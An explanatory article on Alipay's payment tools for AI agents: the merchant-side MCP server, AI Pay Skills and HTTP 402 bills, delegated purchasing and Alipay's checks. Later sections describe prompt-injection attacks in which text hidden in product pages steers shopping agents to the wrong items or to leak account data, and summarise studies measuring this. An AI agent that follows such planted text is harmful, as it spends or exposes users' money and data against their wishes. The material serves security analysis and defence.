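# Alipay's MCP server and payment infrastructure for AI agents

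## What Alipay launched in April 2025 and how the payment server works

Alipay, run by Ant Group, is one of the largest payment platforms in China. Shoppers pay with its app, often by scanning a QR code, and merchants connect their software to it through a developer site called the Alipay open platform. On 15 April 2025 Alipay released the Payment MCP Server, software that lets an AI agent create a payment request, check whether it has been paid, and refund the payment. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling software tools.

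The Payment MCP Server is for agents that collect money for a seller, such as a shop's chatbot that sends a customer a bill. Press accounts often confuse this with spending money for a user, as a shopping assistant does when it buys a train ticket, and most of the wrong statements about the product come from that confusion.

### MCP and tool calls

MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In MCP, the host is the application a person talks to, such as a chat program. Inside the host, a client maintains a connection to one server, according to *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025). The server is a program that offers functions from an outside system, such as a calendar, a database or, in this case, Alipay.

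*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes how a model uses the server's tools. When the host connects, it receives a list of the tools, each with a name and a plain-language description, and adds the list to the text the model reads. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool and writes a tool call, which is the tool's name plus a value for each of its inputs. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses in its answer.

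The model only writes a request, and ordinary software acts on it. But the model decides when to make the request and what to put in it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore calls tools "model-controlled functions" and contrasts them with read-only data sources, which the application controls. This difference matters for a refund, though it hardly matters for a weather lookup.

### The launch

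Alipay launched the server together with ModelScope, a Chinese site where developers share AI models and tools. Developers could get it from ModelScope's directory of MCP servers, Ant's agent-building platform Tbox, and Alipay's own open platform, according to *支付宝推出“支付MCP Server” 魔搭、百宝箱等平台首发上线* (青山, 2025), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网). Huanqiu reported from ModelScope's developer conference that by June 2025 the site had more than 70,000 models and 16 million users, and offered over 4,000 MCP services.

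The first version handled payments on phones and web pages, which Alipay thought was enough for most agents at the time. Alipay's main claim was that developers could connect an agent to its payment service in one step, using ordinary language, and so cover the "last mile" between building an AI service and earning money from it. Alipay also claimed to be the first in China to offer such a service.

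A day later, Ant opened a section on Tbox with more than 30 MCP services, including the payment server. Li Zheng, who heads Tbox, said that building an agent connected to an MCP service took three minutes if Tbox did the hosting. 勃潺 (2025), in *上线30余款MCP服务,蚂蚁百宝箱推出“MCP专区*, also reported that an industry working group co-founded by Ant was still developing a security layer for Tbox when the section opened. The group's technical lead, Wan Xiaofei, said that connections between agents still faced problems with permissions and security.

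Some of the launch coverage was ambiguous about who pays whom, though the server's tools make this clear. FF News' *Alipay Launches MCP Server to Enable Payment Services for AI Agents* said Alipay users could make payments "using simple natural language commands", which sounds like an agent spending a customer's money. But the article also mentioned agents' "payment collection needs", and 勃潺 used the Chinese trade term for accepting payments on a merchant's behalf.

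### The five tools

*MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an Ant Group test of how well models use MCP tools, lists five Alipay tools by name. *Alipay Components*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent toolkit AgentScope, gives the inputs and outputs of five matching functions.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| create-mobile-alipay-payment | order number, title, amount in yuan | text with a payment link for a phone |
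| create-web-page-alipay-payment | order number, title, amount in yuan | text with a payment link for a computer |
| query-alipay-payment | order number | payment status, amount, Alipay's transaction number |
| refund-alipay-payment | order number, refund amount; sometimes a reason and a refund request number | result of the refund |
| query-alipay-refund | order number, refund request number | refund status and amount |

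No tool has an input for the payer's account, card or password. The two "create" tools return a link to a payment request, which somebody may or may not pay.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 MCP tools by whether they read data, analyze it or change something outside the agent. Alipay's two query tools fall in the first group, and its two payment tools and refund tool fall in the third. The third group's share of all tool use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area where the stakes can be high.

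### Setting the server up

The seller needs an Alipay merchant account and an application registered on the open platform, which has an identifier called an app ID. The rest of the set-up is mostly creating and exchanging keys. Software uses a private key, which is kept secret, to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The seller keeps a private key and registers the matching public key with Alipay, so Alipay can check that a request came from that seller. Alipay shares its own public key so the seller can check that a message came from Alipay.

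For agents, Alipay uses a restricted key, which is separate from the merchant's ordinary signing key. Alipay explains the settings on the page for its plugin for Dify, a platform for building AI applications. On the open platform's restricted-key page, the merchant has to switch on "Payment Mcp Server", set the signing method, and select the tools the agent may use. Calls to unselected tools fail with a permission error.

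The merchant can also enter two optional web addresses. Alipay sends the payer's browser to the return address after payment, and sends a message about the result to the notification address.

The server's own configuration can also limit which tools are available. *支付宝 MCP Server 配置指南*, a third-party guide to running the server with the open-source agent program OpenClaw, describes a setting named AP_SELECT_TOOLS that lists the tools the server will offer. By default, it allows all five. The guide also shows a narrower selection that includes payments and payment queries but not refunds.

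Merchants can test all this without real money in Alipay's sandbox, which has its own app ID and keys. The guide recommends doing so before going live. Alipay also publishes a second package, which relays calls from a developer's computer to an MCP service that Alipay runs remotely. According to its instructions, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *@alipay/open-mcp-server*, developers provide the app ID and the restricted private key, and can choose between sandbox and production, which is the default. The sample configuration stores the private key directly in a settings file, so anyone who can read that file can sign requests as the merchant's agent. AgentScope advises developers to keep such keys in environment variables and out of code repositories.

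### A five-yuan tip, step by step

On the plugin page, Alipay demonstrates an assistant that writes a poem, asks for a tip, and can then check the payment or refund it. As an invented example, suppose the tip is 5 yuan and the order number is POEM-001.

A user on a phone asks for a poem about rain. The model writes one and then calls create-mobile-alipay-payment with POEM-001, the title "Tip for a poem", and 5.00. The server adds the merchant's app ID and web addresses from its settings and signs the request with the restricted private key, so the model doesn't need access to the key. Alipay checks the signature against the public key that the merchant registered, and a mismatch produces an error.

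The model receives text containing a payment link, and the assistant shows the link under the poem before any money moves.

The user taps the link, which opens the Alipay app or a payment page in the browser. On a computer, the web tool leads to a QR code that the user scans with a phone. The user confirms the payment in Alipay, outside the conversation and without the agent's involvement. If the user closes the page without paying, they still keep the poem.

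Once the user has paid, Alipay sends its message to the notification address on the merchant's web server. The message doesn't appear in the chat unless the developer has written code to forward it. The assistant can check the payment by calling query-alipay-payment with POEM-001, which returns the status, the amount and Alipay's transaction number. A developer would be wise to require that call, because an assistant that accepts "I've paid" as proof is easy to cheat.

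Now the user decides the poem is bad and wants a refund. The model calls refund-alipay-payment with POEM-001, 5.00 and perhaps a reason. The server signs the request as before, and Alipay returns 5 yuan from the merchant to the payer. A partial refund, such as 2 of the 5 yuan, also needs its own request number, unique within that order. The software can use this number to repeat a request after a dropped connection without refunding twice, and query-alipay-refund uses it to check the result.

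### Who can lose money

Every credential in the example belongs to the merchant, and the agent cannot confirm a payment or withdraw money from the payer's account. A faulty agent could still request 500 yuan instead of 5, or send the same bill twice, and a careless user might confirm it.

Two blog posts from 2026 wrongly present the server as new. *Alipay shipped a Payment MCP Server* (t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, 2026), which also advertises a payment product for agents called MnemoPay, dates the server to April 2026 instead of April 2025. It describes a system with "no user clicking 'confirm purchase'", in which a tool call ends in a settled transaction, but a call to either payment tool ends in a link. *Alipay's MCP Server Brings Payments to AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) presents the server as half of an announcement made the day before. Alipay actually launched AI payment processing that month, a service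 through which sellers charge agents for each use, as *支付宝正式发布“支付宝AI收”，个人开发者0费率使用* (量子位, 2026) reported on 28 April. Wang found the MCP server in the developer notes to that launch, which is probably why a year-old product looked new. Another Alipay service, Alipay AI Pay, handles payments on a user's behalf.

Refunds, by contrast, leave the payer nothing to confirm, because the money comes from the merchant's account. Alipay's plugin page lists refunds among the functions but doesn't mention approval by a person on the merchant's side, and AgentScope's refund function has no input for such approval. A check could still exist elsewhere, but merchants can't safely assume there is one.

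Some host programs ask their user before running a tool. This helps little in a customer-facing agent, because the user is the customer who wants the refund.

Merchants' software can also issue full or partial refunds through Alipay's ordinary API, without a language model, under conditions a programmer set in advance. With the MCP tool, a model decides each case from a conversation with someone who may be lying or may have planted instructions for the model to follow.

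The refund tool's design limits the damage somewhat. A refund requires the order number of a successful payment, and the tool has no field for a recipient, so an agent cannot use it to send money to a stranger. The more likely loss is that the merchant refunds a customer for something they have already received. That loss is small for one order but could be large if an agent handles thousands.

Unintentional mistakes also matter. In 2025, Fan and colleagues tested five models on payment tasks, which got the expected result on the first attempt in 53% to 68% of cases. These figures are weak evidence of how an Alipay agent would perform today because the models are now old, the payment category included PayPal's tools, and some failures came from the payment services rather than the models.

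Repeated refunds are a more specific concern. AgentScope's sample code refunds 50 yuan of a 99.99-yuan order without supplying a request number, although its documentation requires one for partial refunds. The sample then looks up the refund under a number that seems to consist of the order number and a timestamp. If the software generates a new number for each call, a model that retries a partial refund after an error could pay it twice.

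The surest protection is to withhold the refund tool. Stein points out that an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has the tools to do so, so an agent whose restricted key does not cover refunds cannot issue them even if it is told to. Anyone who can edit the server's configuration file can change AP_SELECT_TOOLS, but changing the selection on the restricted-key page requires logging in to the merchant's account on the open platform. A merchant concerned about refunds should therefore set the limit on that page and treat the local setting as a convenience.

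A separate key also helps after a leak. According to the third-party guide, administrators should immediately invalidate a leaked restricted key on the open platform. Because ordinary business runs on a different key, this should not halt the merchant's other sales.

Both controls apply to whole tools, however. Once the merchant has allowed refunds, none of the settings listed on Alipay's plugin page limits the size or daily number of refunds, or holds large ones for review. A merchant who wants such rules has to build them, for instance by having the agent record refund requests and staff issue the refunds. The guide opens all five tools for customer service, but gives only the company's customer-service agent access to them.

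Ant International, which runs the cross-border services Alipay+ and Antom, has a separate MCP server for each. Both servers can query, cancel and refund payments. The *AlipayPlus MCP Server* can also create payments and declare them to customs, and the *Antom MCP Server* can also create payment sessions. Both require a merchant's private key, and there is no mention of a restricted key in either server's set-up instructions.

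## How an agent gets permission to pay for a user

The Payment MCP Server only sends bills. To let an agent pay, a user needs a different product, Alipay AI Pay, which Alipay launched in 2025. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that AI Pay works in Qwen, Alibaba's AI assistant, in the ordering programs of retailers such as Luckin Coffee, and in smart glasses made by Rokid.

Users can confirm each payment, or set conditions in advance and let the agent buy when those conditions are met. With advance permission, nobody reviews the purchase just before payment, so Alipay's checks matter much more.

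### Confirming each purchase

Alipay's own assistant, Abao (阿宝), released in June 2026, asks the user to confirm every payment. In 每日经济新闻's *AI版支付宝来了，巨头们为何争相抢占超级入口* (2026), a reporter told it to order a McDonald's chicken burger. Abao opened the restaurant's mini-program (a small app that runs inside Alipay), picked a nearby branch, added the burger to the basket and opened the payment page, where the reporter had to confirm manually. A 50-yuan phone top-up also needed manual confirmation. Alipay told the newspaper that the user must personally confirm any step involving money.

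Permission to use other services is looser. According to 虎嗅网's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026), a legal commentary, switching to the AI version of Alipay authorises Abao by default to use all mini-programs and to read bills, orders and utility records. Users have to turn these permissions off one by one in the settings. If a merchant has no interface for agents, Abao reads the screen and simulates taps. A user may therefore confirm every payment but approve very few of the steps leading up to it.

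### A bill for 0.02 yuan

Alipay has also published instructions for OpenClaw and similar agent programs that people run themselves, so anyone can see in detail how these payments work. According to Financial IT's *Alipay AI Pay Launches New Service Enabling OpenClaw-Type AI Agents*, a user installs Alipay AI Pay in the agent, says "enable Alipay payment function" and completes an identity check.

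The installation consists of a program called alipay-bot, which communicates with Alipay, and several Skills, each a package of written instructions that teaches an agent one task. Alipay's *Payment Skills*, the open-source repository's description, lists five. One links the user's wallet, one pays ordinary Alipay checkout links, and one pays bills sent over HTTP 402. The other two introduce the product and report problems.

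Web servers answer every request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and Alipay uses it to tell an agent that a resource has a price. Suppose a user wants a research report that a seller offers for 0.02 yuan. Under version 1.0.7 of Alipay's Skill, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent requests the report. The seller's server answers with code 402 and a bill in encoded text.
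2. The agent checks that the user has linked an Alipay wallet. If there is no linked wallet, it switches to the Skill that sets one up.
3. The agent saves the bill to a file, without decoding or changing it, and alipay-bot submits it to Alipay.
4. Alipay returns the product's name, the price, the seller's name, a transaction number and payment links that last about five minutes. The agent copies all of this to the user word for word, then stops.
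5. The user opens a link or scans a QR code, pays in Alipay, and tells the agent.
6. Alipay-bot checks with Alipay that the payment succeeded and requests the report again, this time with proof of payment. The agent passes the report to the user unchanged.
7. The agent sends Alipay a receipt confirming that the report arrived.

Software enforces some of this. Alipay checks the seller's signature on the bill, so an agent that changed the amount from 0.02 to 0.01 should get an error. An agent that skipped ahead to step 6 would find the transaction unpaid and get no report. A user who falsely claims to have paid gets no report either.

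Other steps depend on the model following the Skill's text. Alipay instructs it twice, in bold, to wait for the user after step 4. The Skill also lists mistakes that models tend to make, such as skipping the wallet check or cutting a link short, and forbids inventing transaction numbers or successful payments. A model that ignored any of these instructions could waste the user's time or misreport the outcome, but no money would move until the user paid in Alipay.

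The agent submits the bill without reading the price. It learns the price from Alipay's reply, when it has to stop, so the user decides whether the report is worth the money. The approval covers only that bill, because the agent must start again at each new 402 response and may not reuse an earlier payment. The wallet link lasts longer, and Alipay's wallet Skill, *支付宝支付服务开通和授权*, includes a way to remove it.

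There are few checks on the seller. The agent stops if the seller sends an empty response, but otherwise sends the receipt, no matter how bad the report is.

The website Implexa reproduces the Skill's full text, and ClawHub, a directory of Skills for OpenClaw, lists the same version. ClawHub's automated review, *ClawScan security* (2026), describes the same commands and the same wait for the user. It rates the Skill benign with medium confidence, but warns that installing outside payment software is sensitive in itself.

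Alipay's installation advice is inconsistent. The 402 Skill permits only version 1.0.0 of the software. Before installing it, the agent must get the user's consent and compare a checksum, a code that reveals whether anyone has altered the package. The Skill forbids installing whatever version is latest, to guard against a tampered release, but the repository recommends a one-line command that installs the latest version.

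The Skill for ordinary checkout links has more triggers. Alipay tells the agent to use it when the user wants to pay or when any tool returns an Alipay checkout link. A bill from a seller's Payment MCP Server could therefore trigger it, in which case one agent would collect the payment and another would help the user make it.

### The seller's half of the exchange

For the 402 purchase to work, the seller's server has to issue a bill, recognise proof of payment and release the report. Alipay's service for this is AI payment processing, the pay-per-use product from April 2026. 量子位 reported at the launch that individual developers pay no fee.

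One of Alipay's five Skills is a demonstration seller that sells an introduction to Alipay's AI payment products. The buyer's agent requests the introduction, receives a 402 bill and passes the bill to the payment Skill, as in the example above. Alipay calls the protocol A2M on the seller's side and A402 in the buyer's Skill, but both names describe the same exchange.

HTTP 402 doesn't require the seller to have an agent, because an ordinary web server can send the price. The only model involved may be the buyer's. With the Payment MCP Server, by contrast, the seller has an agent whose model determines when to create a bill.

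*支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (李, 2026) describes three ways to collect payments that Alipay added on 11 September 2026, at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai. Vibe Pay charges for each use of a web page or mini-program that a developer made with AI. Skill Pay lets the author of a Skill charge once or by monthly subscription. Machine Pay automatically charges an agent for each use of a service.

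All three collect money for sellers. TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) lists them as features of a planned consumer wallet, a common confusion between collecting money and spending it.

Machine Pay is hard to reconcile with the 402 Skill, which asks the user to approve each payment. Machine Pay meters usage and charges for it unattended, so the user must have given permission beforehand, but how they do so is unclear from the launch coverage. Something like Machine Pay is clearly needed for small purchases, because an agent that bought fifty reports at 0.02 yuan each would otherwise interrupt its user fifty times to spend one yuan.

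### Permission given in advance

In January 2026 Alipay and several partners, including Qwen and the delivery service Taobao Instant Commerce, announced the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol (ACT), a set of rules for orders and payments made through agents. Qwen was the first to adopt it, on 15 January, so that users could order food and drinks without leaving the chat. The Paypers describes two modes. In instant payment, the user talks to the AI, picks an item and confirms the payment. In delegated authorisation, the user sets conditions such as order times, spending limits and preferred merchants, and the agent then watches for suitable products and buys them without asking again.

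Alipay presented ACT as an open framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a specification. The announcements don't explain how an agent proves that a user set a particular limit, or whose software enforces that limit. Outsiders can check the 402 Skill line by line, but for ACT they have to rely mostly on Alipay's statements.

A later service on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, lets users delegate a purchase to an AI shopping assistant. In The Paypers' example, a user asks the assistant for leggings at a target price and selects an item from its suggestions. Alipay AI Pay then creates a permission for that transaction alone. After the user passes an identity check, the AI monitors the price and places the order once the price meets the target.

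At the September conference, Alipay announced three more services of this kind, for recurring orders (AI周期购), target prices (AI帮你抢) and newly listed or restocked goods (AI帮你订). The table lists them alongside the earlier methods.

| Method | What the user fixes | What the agent decides | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP 402 Skill | whether to pay each bill | which resource to request | after one payment |
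| ACT delegated authorisation | order times, spending limits, merchants | when to buy, and possibly what | not reported |
| Taobao delegation | item and target price | when to order | after one purchase |
| Recurring purchases | product and interval | when to place each order within the schedule | not reported |
| Target-price purchases | product and target price | when to order, once the price is below the target | not reported |
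| Restock purchases | product | when to order, once it is on sale | not reported |

The agent has little freedom in the Taobao version because the user has already chosen the leggings and the price. The agent only waits for the price to fall, like a broker with an order to buy a share below a certain price. It is unclear how long the agent waits if that never happens. The target-price service announced in September sounds very similar and may follow the same single-use rule.

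Recurring purchases can't use single-use permission, because the permission has to outlast the first order. The Paypers suggested that Alipay chose single-use permission to calm worries about open-ended spending by AI. A recurring permission raises the same worries unless it has an end date or a spending cap, and the coverage mentions neither.

李 mentions no maximum price for restock orders. If there is none, a seller could bring back a sold-out product at twice the old price and the agent would still buy it.

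The Paypers compares delegated buying to automatic payment of utility bills, with a price target in place of a billing date. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because an electricity bill varies in amount but comes from the same company for the same thing, whereas ACT's conditions may let the agent choose among products and merchants.

### Checks by Alipay itself

In May 2026, Alipay launched AI Wallet, which lets users monitor their agents. Users open it by searching for "AI Wallet" in the Alipay app. According to the company's press release, carried by Prosper Show, they can manage agents' tasks before and during payment and review their spending afterwards. TechRepublic's *Alipay Launches AI Payment Tools for Shopping Agents* (2026) calls it a "consumer control layer". However, delegation appeals mainly to people who would rather not monitor their agents, so they may not use the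 tool enough to benefit from it.

The wallet agent that Alipay announced in September would do more of the checking for users. In the example that 李 reports, a user asks Qwen to order coffee, and Qwen works out what to order and where. The wallet agent pays only after it has compared the order with what the user asked for, checked that the process stayed within the user's authorisation, and worked out the final amount. Alipay doesn't appear to have released the wallet agent by early December 2026, so this is still a plan.

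The plan is sensible because a shopping agent that misreads a request is unlikely to catch its own mistake. But a second agent helps only if it has a reliable record of the original request. If that record is Qwen's own summary, and Qwen interpreted "two coffees" as "ten", the order will match the record and the second agent will miss the error.

APASS, by contrast, is already part of Alipay AI Pay, according to 李. Ant Group introduced it at the same conference as a system for Know Your Agent (KYA) checks, which means registering an agent and checking its identity and authority before accepting its transactions. According to 财经网's *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (2026), APASS is meant to establish who the agent is, whom it represents, what it may do, and whether its behaviour is trustworthy. It does this by registering agents, continuing to verify them afterwards, checking the intent behind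 a transaction and storing evidence.

When an agent starts a payment, APASS lets it go ahead if the agent is trusted and the purchase fits the user's authorisation. In doubtful cases, Alipay asks the user to confirm. If the agent has clearly exceeded its authority, Alipay refuses the payment and keeps a traceable record.

Suppose a user permits their usual agent to buy a particular pair of leggings for 80 yuan or less. An order from that agent at 79 yuan should go through, and one at 120 yuan should fail. An order at 79 yuan for the same leggings in another colour is harder to judge and might require checking with the user.

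Ant doesn't appear to have published its rules for when the system is doubtful enough to ask the user, or any error rates. If it asks too often, users are back to confirming each purchase, and if it asks too rarely, they find out about mistakes from their account history. This matters less with the 402 Skill, because the user confirms the payment anyway. For delegated purchases, APASS may be the only check on the agent's decision before the user's money is spent.

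In a speech on 27 August, two weeks before the APASS launch, Alipay chairman Han Xinyi discussed three open problems: trust in an agent's identity, levels of autonomy, and the limits of responsibility. 财新网's *支付宝董事长韩歆毅：当Agent替人买单，如何做到“可信支付”？* (2026) reported the speech. APASS mostly addresses the identity problem.

An identity check is also of limited use if other payment companies don't recognise it. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard have started working on a framework to make their Know-Your-Agent (KYA) systems compatible, according to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026).

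### Two published alternatives

Google's protocol for agent payments, AP2, records permission in signed documents called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate secures what is being bought, and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. Ant International's Agentic Mobile Protocol is closer to a standing permission. According to Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, the user links an agent to a wallet once, sets limits and approves them with a passkey, a login credential kept on the user's device. Later payments within those limits need no confirmation in the app. This permission is broader than Taobao's, which covers one item, and better suited to purchases of 0.02 yuan. Ant International released the protocol as open source on 11 September 2026,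 and the first phase covers ten Asian wallets, according to China Economic Review's *Ant to let AI agents shop via digital wallets* (2026). Developers can therefore inspect how AP2 and the Agentic Mobile Protocol define permission, which they can't yet do with ACT.

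## What can go wrong and who bears the loss

A signed mandate or a confirmed payment shows that someone approved a transaction, but not that the agent chose what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for outdoor basketball shoes, and a seller has hidden an instruction in a product description that makes the agent recommend an indoor pair. If the user approves the basket without looking closely, every signature will be valid even though the shoes are the wrong kind.

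In ordinary online shopping, the person who approves a purchase has usually also chosen the product, so their approval is good evidence that they chose it. When an agent shops for them, a program chooses the product, and the person approves only the result or, under delegated authorisation, only the conditions for the purchase.

### Four ways a purchase can fail

An agent can simply misread a request. Nobody has attacked anything, and the order looks like any other.

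The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in a product page, message or file and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

An attacker who compromises the agent's software or steals its keys doesn't need to fool the model at all.

Software can use the permission for one purchase to make another. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when a program loses its connection after paying, tries again and pays twice.

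| Failure | Alipay's main checks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | user's confirmation; APASS for delegated purchases | an order within the limits that the user didn't mean |
| Planted text | the same, plus restrictions on tools and payment links | a poor choice that looks reasonable |
| Compromised software or keys | package checksum; agent registration; a restricted key that merchants can cancel | misuse before anyone notices |
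| Reused permission | one approval per HTTP 402 bill; one purchase per Taobao delegation | extra orders under a permission meant to last, such as a recurring purchase |

Who bears the loss also depends on which way the money flows. If a seller's agent wrongly uses the refund tool, the seller pays. If a user's agent buys the wrong thing, the user pays first and has to get the money back from the seller or Alipay.

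### Security reviews of Alipay's Skills

Automated scanners disagree about how safe Alipay's payment Skills are. Gen Agent Trust Hub's audit of *alipay-pay-for-service* (2026), the Skill for ordinary Alipay checkout links, rated it safe on 1 May. Snyk's audit of the same Skill (2026) gave it a warning and a medium risk rating on 21 September.

Gen Agent Trust Hub credited Alipay with three precautions. The Skill accepts payment links only from Alipay's checkout domains, requires a checksum comparison before installation, and includes instructions for quoting text so that a malicious link can't run as a command. Snyk objected that the agent risks indirect prompt injection because it takes links and order data from chat messages, which outsiders may have written. It also called the payment package an unverified dependency because the package's listing lacked a confirmed link to Alipay's code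 repository. Snyk's third objection, that the Skill has direct access to money, would apply to any payment Skill.

The two companies mostly disagree about how much these features matter. Snyk scored both the injection risk and the dependency at only 0.30, against 1.00 for access to money. But Snyk's concern about links is reasonable. Checking the domain shows only that a payment page belongs to Alipay, so a genuine Alipay bill for a stranger's order would pass, and the user would have to notice the mistake. According to BNE Intellinews' *China's Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents*, the user can then change or cancel the order with a single command.

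The Skill that links a user's wallet did worse. Snyk's *alipay-authenticate-wallet* (2026) failed it in May and rated it high risk, mainly because the model must repeat signed authorisation links word for word, which puts sensitive tokens in its output. The rule has a practical purpose, because a link stops working if the model shortens it.

ClawHub's *alipay-authenticate-wallet* lists six problems that an NVIDIA scanner found in the same Skill. The most serious is that its description claims there is "no security risk", although the Skill installs and runs outside code. Some of its instructions also conflict. The agent must show the program's output with nothing added, but must sometimes add guidance. It may check the wallet only once, but must check again when another payment Skill requires it. Different models may resolve these conflicts differently. The Skill also lets the agent disconnect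 a wallet on request without asking the user to confirm, which would interrupt payments but not lose money.

All 64 security vendors consulted through VirusTotal found the wallet Skill clean. This is good evidence that it contains no known malware, but malware scanners aren't designed to find contradictory instructions. None of these reviews reports an attack on a running Alipay agent, so they identify weak points without measuring how often an attack would work.

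### Attacks on comparable protocols

The four studies below measured attacks on payment systems other than Alipay's. They show how an agent can make a bad purchase with valid authorization records.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Google's AP2 using Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten trials with instructions hidden in a product description, it always ranked the attacker's product first, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's requirements. AP2's signed mandates remained valid throughout.

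The team also posed as a user trying to get other customers' data. The agent exposed another account's data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more.

These samples are small, so ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%, and two out of ten with a rate between about 3% and 56%. The first test also measured which product ranked first, not whether a purchase was completed. AP2's process still required the user to approve the basket, so an attentive user could have refused it.

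An Alipay user's exposure to planted text probably also depends heavily on which agent they connect, because models differ widely in how often they follow such text, and Alipay AI Pay accepts many agents. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) tested planted text on eight models in 1,440 trials. Three cheaper models followed it 99% to 100% of the time, GPT-4o 68%, and Llama 3.3 70B 10%. The other three, including the small Claude 3 Haiku, never did. These models are now old, so the spread is more informative than any single figure.

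Louck also found 33 flaws in the software of three platforms, including 14 in AP2. A better model wouldn't fix these flaws because they don't depend on the model. They include failures to check who controls a payment address and races in which two simultaneous requests both pass a check that should admit only one. Most of the AP2 findings come from analysing its reference code rather than attacking a live service.

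*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical methods to look for such flaws in four protocols: AP2; x402, which also uses HTTP 402 but is separate from Alipay's A402; the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), developed by OpenAI and Stripe; and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and Tempo. The researchers used a program called Tamarin, which takes a protocol's rules and an attacker who can read, change, block and repeat messages. They then specified properties to check, for example that every delivery must follow a settled payment for the same item. Tamarin either proves a property or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it. The researchers also assumed that the agent itself might misbehave because of prompt injection or bad reasoning.

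Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method, and 40 were new: 13 in x402, 12 in MPP, 10 in AP2 and 5 in ACP. Many involve steps that are valid individually but go wrong in combination. In one MPP case, a server records a charge, its reply is lost, and a retry records the charge again. In AP2's software kit, a developer can leave out the check that ties a payment to the final checkout, so a permission could be attached to a different purchase.

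The researchers tested the 13 new x402 findings on three real implementations. Five worked on all three. Another two worked only on Coinbase's, because the others had extra checks that stopped them. The remaining six applied only to Coinbase's, because the others lacked the relevant features. Jiang and colleagues caution that their 40 findings are inconsistencies in protocols, not 40 proven vulnerabilities in services people use.

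Permissions can also be broader than they look. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent pay a coffee company up to 25 dollars by Friday. The user's cryptocurrency wallet displays the right company, amount and date, but for one common type of permission, Friday is only the deadline for submitting it. Once someone has submitted it, whoever holds the company's key can take the 25 dollars months later and send it anywhere. Of the 2,130 signed permissions the team generated, 1,680 allowed a transfer outside the user's instructions, and 265 of those passed both a check of the displayed terms and a list of approved addresses. A checker rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450 by working out every transfer each permission allowed.

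Alipay runs both the wallet and the payment system, so it avoids some of these problems, such as a blockchain reversing a payment after delivery. But replies get lost on any network, and any lasting permission can be broader than its description.

### Confirmation or preset limits

The best argument for confirming every payment is that the user can refuse a wrong one whether the agent misread the request, followed a planted instruction or duplicated an order. Xinhua's *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* (2026) reported in August that agent payments worldwide were still mostly at the stage where a person gives the final approval.

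*Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that users will face thousands of requests for approval as agents multiply, and will start to approve them by reflex. Confirmation may then protect the payment company more than the user, because the company has a record of an approval that the user barely thought about.

Preset limits let users save their attention for larger purchases, but they also give the agent more authority than any one purchase needs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that this conflicts with least privilege, the security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires.

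*Agent想花我的钱，要先过信任这一关* (唐辰, 2026), a column for the technology site DoNews, describes three modes that Alipay offers. The user can confirm key transactions, set rules such as automatic payment for physical goods under 200 yuan, or give the agent a fixed allowance.

An allowance of 200 yuan caps total spending at that amount, but a rule that approves each purchase under 200 yuan doesn't limit the total. An agent could buy ten items at 199 yuan each and spend 1,990 yuan without breaking the rule. Users who choose a price rule should also set a total budget, which 唐辰 says AI Wallet allows.

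WeChat Pay took a more cautious route in June 2026 with a separate card for AI purchases. According to *支付战争的三个新赛点* (郑嘉意, 2026), the user moves money onto the card, sets a limit, and still confirms each payment on a phone. Even if the confirmation fails, the rest of the user's money is out of reach.

Alipay's chairman, Han Xinyi, seems cautious with his own money too. At the September conference in Shanghai, a moderator asked four executives how much they would let an agent spend in one payment next year. *AI支付进入“ChatGPT时刻”？* (李, 2026) reports that Han gave the lowest figure, 200 yuan. A Mastercard executive said he would let it spend as much as he would himself, and Alibaba's chief scientist said there was no upper limit if it was safe. Han was the only one of the four who had used AI payment, to buy nuts and seaweed for a little over 40 yuan.

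Han's August speech listed identity, autonomy and liability as open problems. 财新网 sees practical problems behind them, such as how to confirm the scope of a user's permission and how to separate what the user intended from what the agent did on its own. The industry has started to classify autonomy, and JD.com has proposed levels from L0, where a person pays, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous. Liability is harder because a payment can be within the user's permission and still be a mistake.

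Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the People's Bank of China, raised the same problem at the forum where Han spoke. According to Xinhua, Lu said that the output of model-based agents is partly random and their reasoning isn't transparent, so blindly giving them authority over transactions would damage the trust that payments depend on. He added that existing rules and dispute procedures assume a person makes the final decision, and don't suit payments that an agent starts.

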